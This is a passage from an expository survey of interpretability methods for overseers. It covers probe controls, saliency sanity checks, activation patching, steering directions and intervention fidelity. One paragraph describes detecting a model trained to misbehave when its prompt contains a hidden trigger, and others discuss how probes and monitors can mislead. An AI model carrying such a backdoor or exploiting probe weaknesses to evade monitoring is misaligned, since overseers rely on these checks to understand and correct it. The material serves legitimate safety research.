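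The harm begins when someone relies on one of the rivals for a prediction on which they differ. Suppose that A and B in the redundant network are two copies of a warning that makes a bank's model refuse a loan. An engineer who has found the circuit with A alone has an explanation that fits every application. But the engineer will tell the overseer that switching off A would stop the refusals, when B would still cause them. Similarly, an engineer can use the parasite feature to lower a sum by ten, but relying on it gives the wrong answer about whether the model would have made a mistake if it had lost track of the carry.

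Rival explanations may also agree on every input tried so far and disagree on others. "The model refuses anyone who earns less than $35,000" and "the model refuses anyone who earns less than $35,000 or is over 75" fit the same records if nobody over 75 has applied. The overseer needs to know which is true when a 76-year-old applies.

An overseer therefore doesn't need a unique explanation, provided that every explanation that fits the evidence leads to the same answer to the overseer's question. When two explanations lead to different answers, engineers can make the change for which the predictions differ and see which is right. To do this, they first have to find the competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues could list them all for a network with a handful of units, but no one can do so for a large language model, where an engineer usually has one explanation that fits and doesn't know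 how many others there are.

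## Tests of probes and attributions

An engineer who has found one explanation usually can't list the alternatives, but can check whether the same method gives an equally good result where there is nothing to find. Researchers have trained probes on meaningless labels, drawn saliency maps for networks with scrambled weights, and looked for knowledge in untrained networks. These checks catch results that come more from the method than from the model. Testing whether the model uses a property that a probe detects requires a different experiment, in which researchers change the property and observe the output.

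### Probes that learn random labels

A probe is itself a small trained model, so a high score may mean only that the probe has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task. Their probes assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a tag at random for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred, so that "cat" might always have tag 7 and "ran" tag 31. Training would not lead a language model to represent these random pairings, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random tags its selectivity.

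The probes read the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe, which only weights and adds activations, correctly predicted 97.2 percent of the real tags and 71.2 percent of the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The scores on the real tags alone would not have distinguished the two probes. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units left the real score at 97.2 percent but cut the random one to 80.6.

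The control also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which lets a probe look up each word's usual tag.

Others doubt that random tags are a good way to evaluate probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word a single tag, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb, so the task rewards pure memorization and looks nothing like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its new kind of probe got 74.48 percent of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test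 in the same paper had suggested the opposite. Selectivity is thus a useful warning about large probes but an uncertain way to rank them. Even the most selective probe only identifies properties of the sentence, such as which words are nouns, and does not show what the model would have predicted if its activations had not carried that information.

### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map meant to explain why a network labelled a photograph "bird" should change if they destroyed what the network had learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on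 the correct labels. They used a large photograph classifier and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. It and Guided GradCAM, a method built on it, produced almost the same maps however many layers were random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a network. Maps of the plain gradient changed, as they should.

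With integrated gradients, the bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the label, stopped matching the original almost at once. A linear model shows how this can happen. With a baseline of zero, the method multiplies each pixel's value by its weight. If a blank pixel has the value 0 and a bright one the value 5, weights of 3 and −2 give scores of 0 and −10, and random weights of −1 and 4 give 0 and 20. Without the signs, both maps are blank where the picture is blank and strong where it is bright, so they look mostly like the picture.

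A saliency map that would look the same for a network with random weights can't be used to answer any what-if question about the trained network. At best, it shows where the edges in the picture are. Passing this randomization test proves much less than failing it, because a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about how changing a pixel would affect the output. The theorems on attribution scores imply this for integrated gradients.

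Failing a sanity check may also be weaker evidence against a saliency method than it seems. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Yona and colleagues argued that the result depends on the images used. They combined several objects, or parts of objects, in one image to separate the regions relevant to different labels. Guided backpropagation then passed. If an image contains one object on a plain background, a trained and an untrained network may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps would not show a fault in the method.

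### Findings in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects reports of similar failures in AI research, where probes, saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

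The paper proposes a statistical test as a remedy. Researchers choose a score for their finding, such as a probe's accuracy, and apply the whole method first to the trained network and then to B copies with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p = 8/101, or about 0.08, and the finding fails the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get below that threshold if none of them matches the trained network.

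One experiment used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer distinguished positive from negative reviews much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a second experiment, on grammatical tags, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. A third experiment tried to read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model, Pythia-160m. The word embeddings, which are the numbers that represent the words before any layer processes them, accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the final layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

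Probes do so well on untrained networks because these networks scramble the words but preserve the differences between them. "Terrible" and "wonderful" still produce different activations, and the probe learns which is which. The probe on the trained BERT is therefore right about the reviews. But the comparison undermines the claim that BERT's training created what the probe detects, since the probe would have done about as well on an untrained network.

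That is a what-if question about the finding, and its answer doesn't settle whether BERT's outputs depend on sentiment. If a probe does no better on the trained network than on the random copies, the network may still use information that came in with the words. Beating the random copies doesn't show use either, because a trained network may compute something that its later layers ignore. The paper calls the test a low bar. The test takes little compute, and researchers can adapt it by randomizing only one block of layers or by shuffling the labels, depending on which alternative they want to exclude.

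### Removing what a probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested how well BERT predicts words after its activations lose a property that a probe can detect. They removed the property by iterative nullspace projection, the method described earlier for grammatical number. A property with many possible values needs a probe with one row of weights for each value, so each round removes several directions. If the rows form a matrix W, the projected activation vector h′ satisfies Wh′ = 0, which means it lies in the nullspace of W. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a new probe did no more than one point better than always guessing the most common value. They then passed the final vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words and counted how often its predictions were correct.

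This can remove a great deal. The 41 types of grammatical relation cost 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a model might fail after such a loss whatever the directions had meant. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed equal numbers of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT got about 94 percent of the words right. The other results, in percent except for the number of directions, were:

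| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common value | Directions removed | Words right without the property | Words right without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
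| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about parts of speech or named entities damaged BERT's word predictions far more than removing random directions did, so this information helps cause BERT's word choices and is not only correlated with them. Elazar and colleagues draw the same conclusion about grammatical relations, but there removing random directions alone lowered BERT's score by 82 points, compared with 87 for removing the relations. A probe could detect phrase boundaries well, yet BERT did no worse without them.

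In these runs, BERT could see the word it had to reproduce. Elazar and colleagues also ran the test with the word hidden, as Google had done in training. Removing information about phrase starts then lowered accuracy from 57.7 percent to 56.9, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2. Removing random directions instead lowered it to 57.5 and 57.3, respectively. The effect is small, but it means the conclusion that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries holds only when the word is visible. The conclusion also holds only for the last layer, because BERT may have already used the boundaries in earlier layers.

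Removing a property can also remove unrelated information, which violates condition M4. To check for this, the researchers added the property back as a separate input and retrained the final step. Accuracy rose to 97.3 percent for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so the 738 removed directions must have carried other information that BERT needed.

As a shortcut, researchers often remove only the first probe's direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared this with removing each of 200 random directions that had about the same activation variance. Removing the probe's direction did more harm than removing any of the random ones, but it did not erase the property. Such an experiment shows that the output depends on that direction, but it can't reliably show how the model would perform without the property.

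### Reasoning that isn't in words

Some newer models do part of their reasoning without writing it down. A latent reasoning model feeds its last activation vector back in as its next input instead of first turning it into a word. An overseer can't read these "latent thoughts", but researchers found patterns in them that looked like reasoning. The thoughts of Coconut, a model that worked out connections between points in a graph, appeared to hold several candidate routes at once and then settle on the right one. Those of another model, CODI, appeared to hold the intermediate results of arithmetic problems.

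Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, rebuilt Coconut and CODI from GPT-2 small, an early language model, and added controls. A "pause" model followed Coconut's training schedule but replaced its thoughts with fixed, learned placeholders, so it could not feed anything back, yet it produced the same search pattern. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback but had a disturbed training schedule produced the reverse pattern, with the correct candidates fading as the search went deeper. On arithmetic, the pause model's placeholders matched true intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did. Feeding thoughts back therefore did not create the patterns.

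The researchers also removed the thoughts, or placeholders, when the models were answering. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Graph, with thoughts | Graph, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, disturbed schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Pause model | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

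On the graph problems, the search pattern did not reliably indicate which models would answer well, since Coconut with the disturbed schedule showed the reverse pattern and still got 96.0 percent right. The original Coconut would have answered just as well with no thoughts, so the pattern was not the reason for its answers. On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI clearly needed their thoughts, but this doesn't show that their answers depended on the readable numbers, because deleting a thought also deletes everything else in it.

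Changing a model's thoughts may change its answer even if the model can do without them. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in the thoughts to which the training error was most sensitive and amplified them by up to a hundred times. On graph problems, this flipped the answers of Coconut and the pause model significantly more often than amplifying random directions did. Whether an answer "would have changed if the thought had been different" therefore depends on how different the thought is, which a yes-or-no finding omits. These were small models with six thoughts each, trained on one task at a time, and larger models may rely on their thoughts more.

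### How well a good probe steers

Researchers use "the network represents this" for claims of very different strength. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes three such claims. A property is weakly decodable if a probe reads it correctly in new examples similar to its training data. A probe trained only on scenes where the robot must fetch a red mug could do this by always locating the red mug. The property is strongly decodable if the same probe remains correct when researchers alter the scene, so that it can be used to answer what-if questions about the input. It is steerable if shifting the activations has the effect that altering the scene would have had.

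The best direction for reading a property need not be the best one for changing it. Suppose activation a goes up by 1 when a statement is true but also varies with the statement's topic, while activation b varies with the topic alone:

a = truth + topic, b = topic

A perfect probe computes a − b, because subtracting b removes the topic's contribution to a, just as subtracting the weight of the box gave the weight of the goods. On average, true and false statements differ only in a. A push of length 1 along the probe's direction raises a by 0.71 and lowers b by 0.71, while the same push along the average difference raises a by 1. If the later layers respond only to a, pushing along the probe's direction has 71 percent of the effect of pushing along the average difference. If they compute a − b, it has 141 percent. The probe is equally accurate in both cases, so distinguishing between them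 requires an intervention.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in three models from different companies, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions of the form

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the average difference between the two classes and Σ describes how activations vary within a class. When the topic has a variance of 1, the example gives w in proportion to (1 + λ, −1). A small λ yields the probe that cancels the topic, and a large one approaches the plain average difference. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each push so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

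The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the average difference. However, the best truthfulness probe was only 21 to 64 percent as effective as the average difference at making the models favour true answers. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the average difference. An overseer could have trusted all these probes to sort answers, but could not have predicted from their scores which would also change the model's behaviour efficiently.

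Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an account of what else is needed. For a small push, they show mathematically that the change in a concept's probability is approximately a product:

effect ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the output. Responsiveness is greatest when words that express the concept are already somewhat likely in the context, but not certain. Alignment is the correlation between those words and the words the push makes more likely, so it can be negative. Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84 percent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. With poor alignment, a push could suppress the concept it was supposed to promote.

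All three factors depend on the text the model is processing. The typical model responded strongly to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions at a time, about 1 percent of the dimensions, and these directions varied with the text. The relationship between a probe's direction and the output therefore often has a narrow range of invariance, and an answer that is right for one prompt may be wrong for another. The result also suggests confining probes to directions with high capacity. When Shafran and Geva did this, steering improved by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, while detection became only 3 percent less accurate.

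The gap between detection and control can be much wider. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the average difference between the model's activations on real and invented names gave a direction that separated the two without error. Pushing the activations along this direction should have made the model decline more questions about invented names, but it declined fewer and made up more answers. A direction the researchers picked by hand did better, reducing fabrication from about 70 to 40 percent of 100 invented names, with no refusals on 50 real ones.

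Such surprises happen partly because many directions can separate the same examples. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) sorted a language model's medical errors into three types using two quite different sets of directions. Both sets were right about 51 percent of the time, compared with about a third by chance, so their accuracy couldn't be used to choose which set to edit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a more successful detector, for a model trained to misbehave when its prompt contained a trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to whether it was doing something dangerous. This direction identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. They thought that the activations for triggered and untriggered cases were so far apart that many directions would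 have worked. The detector is therefore good enough for blocking outputs, but it doesn't show how to repair the model.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows how a probe can mislead someone who uses it to judge a repair. The researchers broke a true-or-false probe down into the features of a sparse autoencoder. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the model's answers far more often than removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe. But the probe's reading changed by 0.24 on a relative scale when they removed the probe-only features and by only 0.05 when they removed the shared ones, so an engineer relying on the probe would have preferred the less effective edit.

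A correct finding that a network doesn't use a feature may apply to only one of its outputs. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, a 2026 physics study, examined a network with separate outputs for a particle's direction and for the uncertainty of that estimate. Removing a readable feature changed the error in direction by 0.034 degrees, barely more than the 0.024 degrees reported for unrelated features. Replacing all the final activations with their average moved the direction estimate by 56.4 degrees. The same set of features did matter for the uncertainty output.

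### Directions that proved causal

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used 200 questions to find a direction that tracks whether a language model's answer is correct, then steered the model along it on 617 other questions. Going from the strongest push one way to the strongest push the other changed accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed it by −0.8 points, which is within chance. The learned direction also beat the controls by at least 4 points in all six models tested. The original finding showed only which answers were likely to be wrong, but the test added support for a claim about what the model would have done, on average, if its activations had lain further along that direction.

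Such a claim requires a random direction as a control. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that removing the direction for one of several moral concerns did the most harm to the model's text about that concern. This would be expected if the model used the direction, but the researchers had no random control and describe the result as preliminary.

The success rate of causal tests depends on which cases are counted. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) looked in GPT-2 small for autoencoder features that matched 83 concepts. Only seven features passed a fairly lenient test of similarity, and intervening on six of them had some effect. That is 86 percent of the features that passed the first test, but 7 percent of the original concepts. With only seven features, the estimates of the effects' size and specificity are very uncertain. Elazar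 and colleagues' results for visible words give three clear successes out of six, or four if grammatical relations are counted.

These counts can't be pooled, because each study used its own concepts and its own standard for what counts as an effect. They do suggest that when a direction predicts a property accurately, it quite often has some influence on the output. The direction's accuracy is a poor guide to the size of that influence, and occasionally even to its sign.

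A causal direction may also work for some errors and not for others. Sadeghi and Becker looked for a direction that separates questions a model can answer from those it can't, and used it to push three models towards "unknown". Among wrong answers that a model rarely repeated when asked again, the share that changed to answers such as "I don't know" rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, against 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction. Among wrong answers that the model gave consistently, the share rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points. An overseer could rightly say that the model would have abstained on many of the inconsistent errors if engineers had pushed it this way, but it would still have given a wrong answer for most of the consistent ones.

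## Experiments that change a model's internal states

In activation patching, unlike in steering, the new value comes from the network itself, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess how strong to make the change. A positive result answers a what-if question about the network, but researchers often claim to have answered a broader one.

### The France and Germany patch

Millière and Buckner describe the France and Germany example step by step:

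1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and store all its activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". It answers "Berlin".
3. Run the Germany prompt again, but overwrite one component, such as a layer's output at the country's name, with its stored value from the France run. Let everything after it respond.
4. Compare this third run with the second.

Researchers usually measure the change in the probability of "Paris" or in a difference between logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Berlin" is 5 in the France run, −4 in the Germany run, and 2 after the patch. The patch has recovered (2 + 4) / (5 + 4) = 0.67 of the difference between the prompts, and the model now scores "Paris" above "Berlin".

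This result shows what the model would have answered to the Germany prompt if this component had taken the value it takes on the France prompt. The patch meets all four of Woodward's conditions for an intervention on the component. The component no longer depends on the word "Germany" (M1), and the patch changes nothing else directly (M2 and M4). The France prompt supplied the new value but has no other effect on the patched run (M3).

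The experiment doesn't show that the model needs this component to answer the France prompt. To test that, researchers would have to patch in the other direction, from Germany into France. Even then, they could miss a real cause. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that normally inactive backup components can take over when researchers disable another component.

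One patch also doesn't show what the component carries. It might hold the country, or it might already hold the answer "Paris". Researchers could distinguish these by patching the same stored value into "The official language of Germany is". If the model answers "French", the component probably carries the country. If the model answers "Paris", the component was carrying the answer. Each new pair of prompts extends the range over which the finding holds by one case, so a single pair doesn't show whether it holds for Spain.

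### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that even if patching shows where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there is not necessarily the easiest way to correct it.

Causal tracing locates facts in a model by a kind of patching in which the second prompt is a damaged copy of the first. In one example, a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations in a few layers at a time and measure what fraction of the lost probability returns. If restoring some layers raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.60, the tracing effect would be (0.60 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.65.

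They changed facts using ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer, a part of a language model that processes the activations at each word separately. Each edit was meant to make the model give a false answer. They scored it by dividing the increase in that answer's probability by the largest increase possible. An edit that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 would score 0.97 / 0.98, or about 0.99.

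Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could output correctly, and tried editing them at nine layers. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the tracing effect correlated with editing success at −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

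A weakness of these correlations is that edits scored above 96 percent on average at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the high scores also support the practical conclusion, since engineers could insert a false answer at almost any layer, whether or not tracing had found the fact there.

The way language models combine their layers makes this less puzzling. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. Suppose that for "Paris is located in", three layers add 5, 0 and 1 to the score for "France", while the score for "Italy" is 2. Tracing would correctly pick out the first layer. But an engineer could change the second layer to add 8 to the score for "Italy", and the model would then answer "Italy", with a score of 10 against 6 for "France".

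The tracing and editing results in this example are both true. The tracing result shows how the answer would have changed if the first layer's contribution had been missing, and the editing result shows how it would change if the second layer did something new. The error is to infer the second from the first. Hase and colleagues also tried to make the two questions more alike by editing the model to give the *true* answer when the subject was noisy. Tracing effects then did correlate with editing success, but the choice of layer remained a far better predictor. An overseer who sends a model back for repair should therefore ask how well the repair worked on altered prompts and related facts, and not only whether engineers had located the error first.

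### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

A whole component usually carries several properties at once, so researchers often patch only one direction within it. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let p_A and p_B be the readings along it for prompts A and B. Patching from A into B changes B's activation vector h_B to

h_B′ = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Makelov and colleagues showed that this can change the output as if v carried the property of interest, even when the network doesn't normally use v that way. This can happen in a component with just two activations. The first differs between the prompts but is disconnected, meaning that no later part of the network uses it. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is 0 for both prompts. In this example, the output equals the second activation, and v = (1, 1)/√2, which points halfway between the two activations'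 axes.

| Run | Disconnected activation | Dormant activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt B | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, with both activations copied from A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, patched along v only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The readings along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds (1, 1) to B's activations. The prompts differ only in the disconnected activation, but the patch changes the output only through the dormant one. The patch therefore violates M2 as an intervention on the property that distinguishes the prompts, because it changes the output by another route. The parasite feature in the addition example had the same fault. Copying the whole component is a useful check here because it has no effect on the output.

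Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a language model that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to carry the order of the two names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect similar directions in many MLP layers, because these layers have many directions that don't affect any later part of the network and so supply the disconnected half. When they ran the same search in the residual stream, they found a direction that did carry the order of the names, and they confirmed its role with further experiments.

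They also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit of the weights. An edit may therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer where the fact isn't stored, which would help explain the results of Hase and colleagues.

Several researchers who had developed or used distributed alignment search disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the illusions observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credit the examples with advancing the field.

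The two-activation example shows why the definition is hard to apply. If d is the disconnected activation and m is the dormant one, we can also describe the component by u = (d + m)/√2 and w = (d − m)/√2. The output is m = (u − w)/√2. For both prompts u equals w, so their effects cancel. If u and w were two separate units in the network, we would have no reason to call u's effect an illusion. By Woodward's definition, u would be a direct cause of the output, because changing u while holding w fixed changes the output.

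Makelov and colleagues accept that a network could contain such cancelling pairs, but think it implausible that nearly every relevant MLP layer does. The algebra is the same under either description, so it can't settle this. An engineer could look for prompts on which u and w differ, or for earlier parts of the network that change one without the other. If there are none, patching u alone tests the network in a state it never enters by itself.

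### States the network never reaches

In the last row of the table, the dormant activation has a value that neither prompt produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions create unnatural states like this, and when it matters.

A patch can push a network's activations outside their natural region even if every number in it is ordinary. Suppose that a network's natural activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that enough patches of this kind will leave any region of natural activations except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

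They then examined three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search. All three moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution. Other experiments deliberately move activations further, some by multiplying a feature's value by as much as 15.

Unnatural activations are often harmless. If later layers ignore the direction in which an activation has moved, or respond only to whether it is positive or negative, the output will be the same as for a natural activation. But the change can do harm if it activates a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues build a small network in which this happens. Three units feed into a score, and the network assigns an input to class A if the score is positive and to class B otherwise. The experimenter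 tries to turn the activations for B inputs into activations for A inputs by adding the average difference between the two classes.

| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
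| Average of the two A inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The experiment is less successful than it looks. Both B inputs become A, but the first does so through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The average was also a poor choice, because the midpoint between the two A inputs (last row) isn't itself in class A. The difference between averages therefore doesn't describe what class membership depends on.

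None of this violates M1 to M4 if the variable is the whole set of activations. Woodward's conditions restrict how a change reaches the outcome, but they don't require the new value to be one the system could have reached on its own. The rule "more of the A direction makes the input an A" has a problem with invariance instead. It has the same defect as a version of Galileo's law that Hitchcock and Woodward rejected because it was right at a few chosen heights and wrong between them.

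Whether an unnatural state matters depends on the decision. An engineer who plans to deploy the model with the change permanently in place needs to know what the model does in that state, however unnatural. But an overseer who asks why the unaltered model produced an output is asking about alternatives that model could have reached.

A test on too few prompts can mislead even the engineer. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. When this number is 0.5, the model still assigns the first altered B input to A. When it is 1, the model assigns that input to C, although it would not assign any of the natural inputs to C. They call this a dormant behavioural change and recommend testing interventions in varied contexts, since nobody can test them in every context.

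As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to distributed alignment search that keeps each patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty cut the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions it found also worked better on classes left out of the search. But Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless, and a smaller distance doesn't rule out that patching has activated a normally inactive part of the network.

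### How often an intervention works

The position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can't yet rely on many interventions to repair models, for three reasons. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once. The same change may not have the same effect on similar inputs. Several different features may also appear to control one behaviour, and researchers have no principled way to identify the true cause.

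A feature can have several effects without breaking any of Woodward's conditions, just as a drug can lower a fever and also upset the stomach. But having several effects does make the feature's name doubtful and a repair riskier. Inconsistent effects are a more serious problem for explanation because they mean that the relationship has a narrow range of invariance or depends on a background condition that nobody has included as a variable. Lee and colleagues give the example of a refusal feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text, which failed to carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. An overseer who relied on it to explain refusals in a chat product would have no grounds for using it on documents.

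Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to come with predictable effects and clear criteria for failure, but they don't measure how common the three faults are. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, supplies a way to put a number on the reliability of a particular claim. Researchers must first state which inputs the claim covers, how they will choose interventions, and how they will score each result between 0 and 1. The claim is then about the average score,

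θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where X is an input and I an intervention, both drawn at random by the stated rules, and Y is the score. For patching, Y can be the recovery calculated earlier for France and Germany, with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1.

A sample of runs gives only an estimate of θ. If researchers fix the number of runs n in advance, a standard result guarantees that the estimate is within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the true average with 95 percent confidence, or within 0.03 for 2,000 runs. But researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when they like them, which invalidates the guarantee. The simplest correction widens the margin to 0.07. A second method, which accounts for how little the scores vary, reduced it to about 0.005 in Asiaee's experiments on patching.

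Researchers may also concentrate on interventions where they expect the explanation to fail, as long as they correct for choosing those more often. If they choose an intervention ten times as often as they would under the stated rule, each of its results counts a tenth as much. In Asiaee's tests, this method was better at finding failures than at confirming that an accurate explanation was accurate.

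The patching experiments used GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John. Restoring only three attention heads recovered 0.964 of the model's preference for the right name, and restoring thirteen recovered 0.972. With the better method, about 100 runs were enough to establish that average recovery was at least 0.90 in each case. For the thirteen heads, 2,000 runs established an average of at least 0.966, which means that recovery can be one half or less on at most about 7 percent of prompts. An overseer who needs to know about one prompt can get a more direct answer by having an engineer run the patch on it.

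A second set of experiments shows how strongly such a number depends on the interventions chosen. Asiaee simplified the second hidden layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, reducing it from 512 units to 256 in several ways. Asiaee then swapped activations between pairs of images in both the original and the simplified network, and recorded how often the two networks chose the same digit after the swap.

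| How the layer was simplified | Agreement when each activation has a 10% chance of being swapped | Agreement when the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

These figures come close to measuring a range of invariance. The best simplified network almost always gives the right answer to what-if questions about small changes, but is wrong nearly a third of the time about large ones. Reporting only the first column would greatly overstate what the explanation can do. For large changes, the result also depended on how researchers scored disagreement. In one comparison, fidelity was 0.674 when they counted matching digits and 0.578 when they compared the networks' probabilities for all ten digits.

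Asiaee acknowledges that such a certificate can't show that researchers have identified the right causal structure. The dormant pathway in the two-activation example would easily qualify for one, because patching along v from A into B changes the output to 1 every time. More runs would only increase our confidence in a misleading result.

### Predicting an intervention's effect in advance

Engineers can also try to design a model from the start so that people can use its explanations to answer what-if questions. In one design, the concept bottleneck, the model first represents its input as named concepts and then bases its output on them. Lee and colleagues cite a concept bottleneck system that assesses arthritis from knee X-rays and made better predictions when medical experts corrected its concepts.

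The company Guide Labs has applied the idea to a general language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. In the company's report on it, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), an explanation has to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone makes it. Let Δ̂ be the change in a word's logit that the explanation implies, and Δ the change that engineers observe when they run the altered model. The agreement requirement is

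|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

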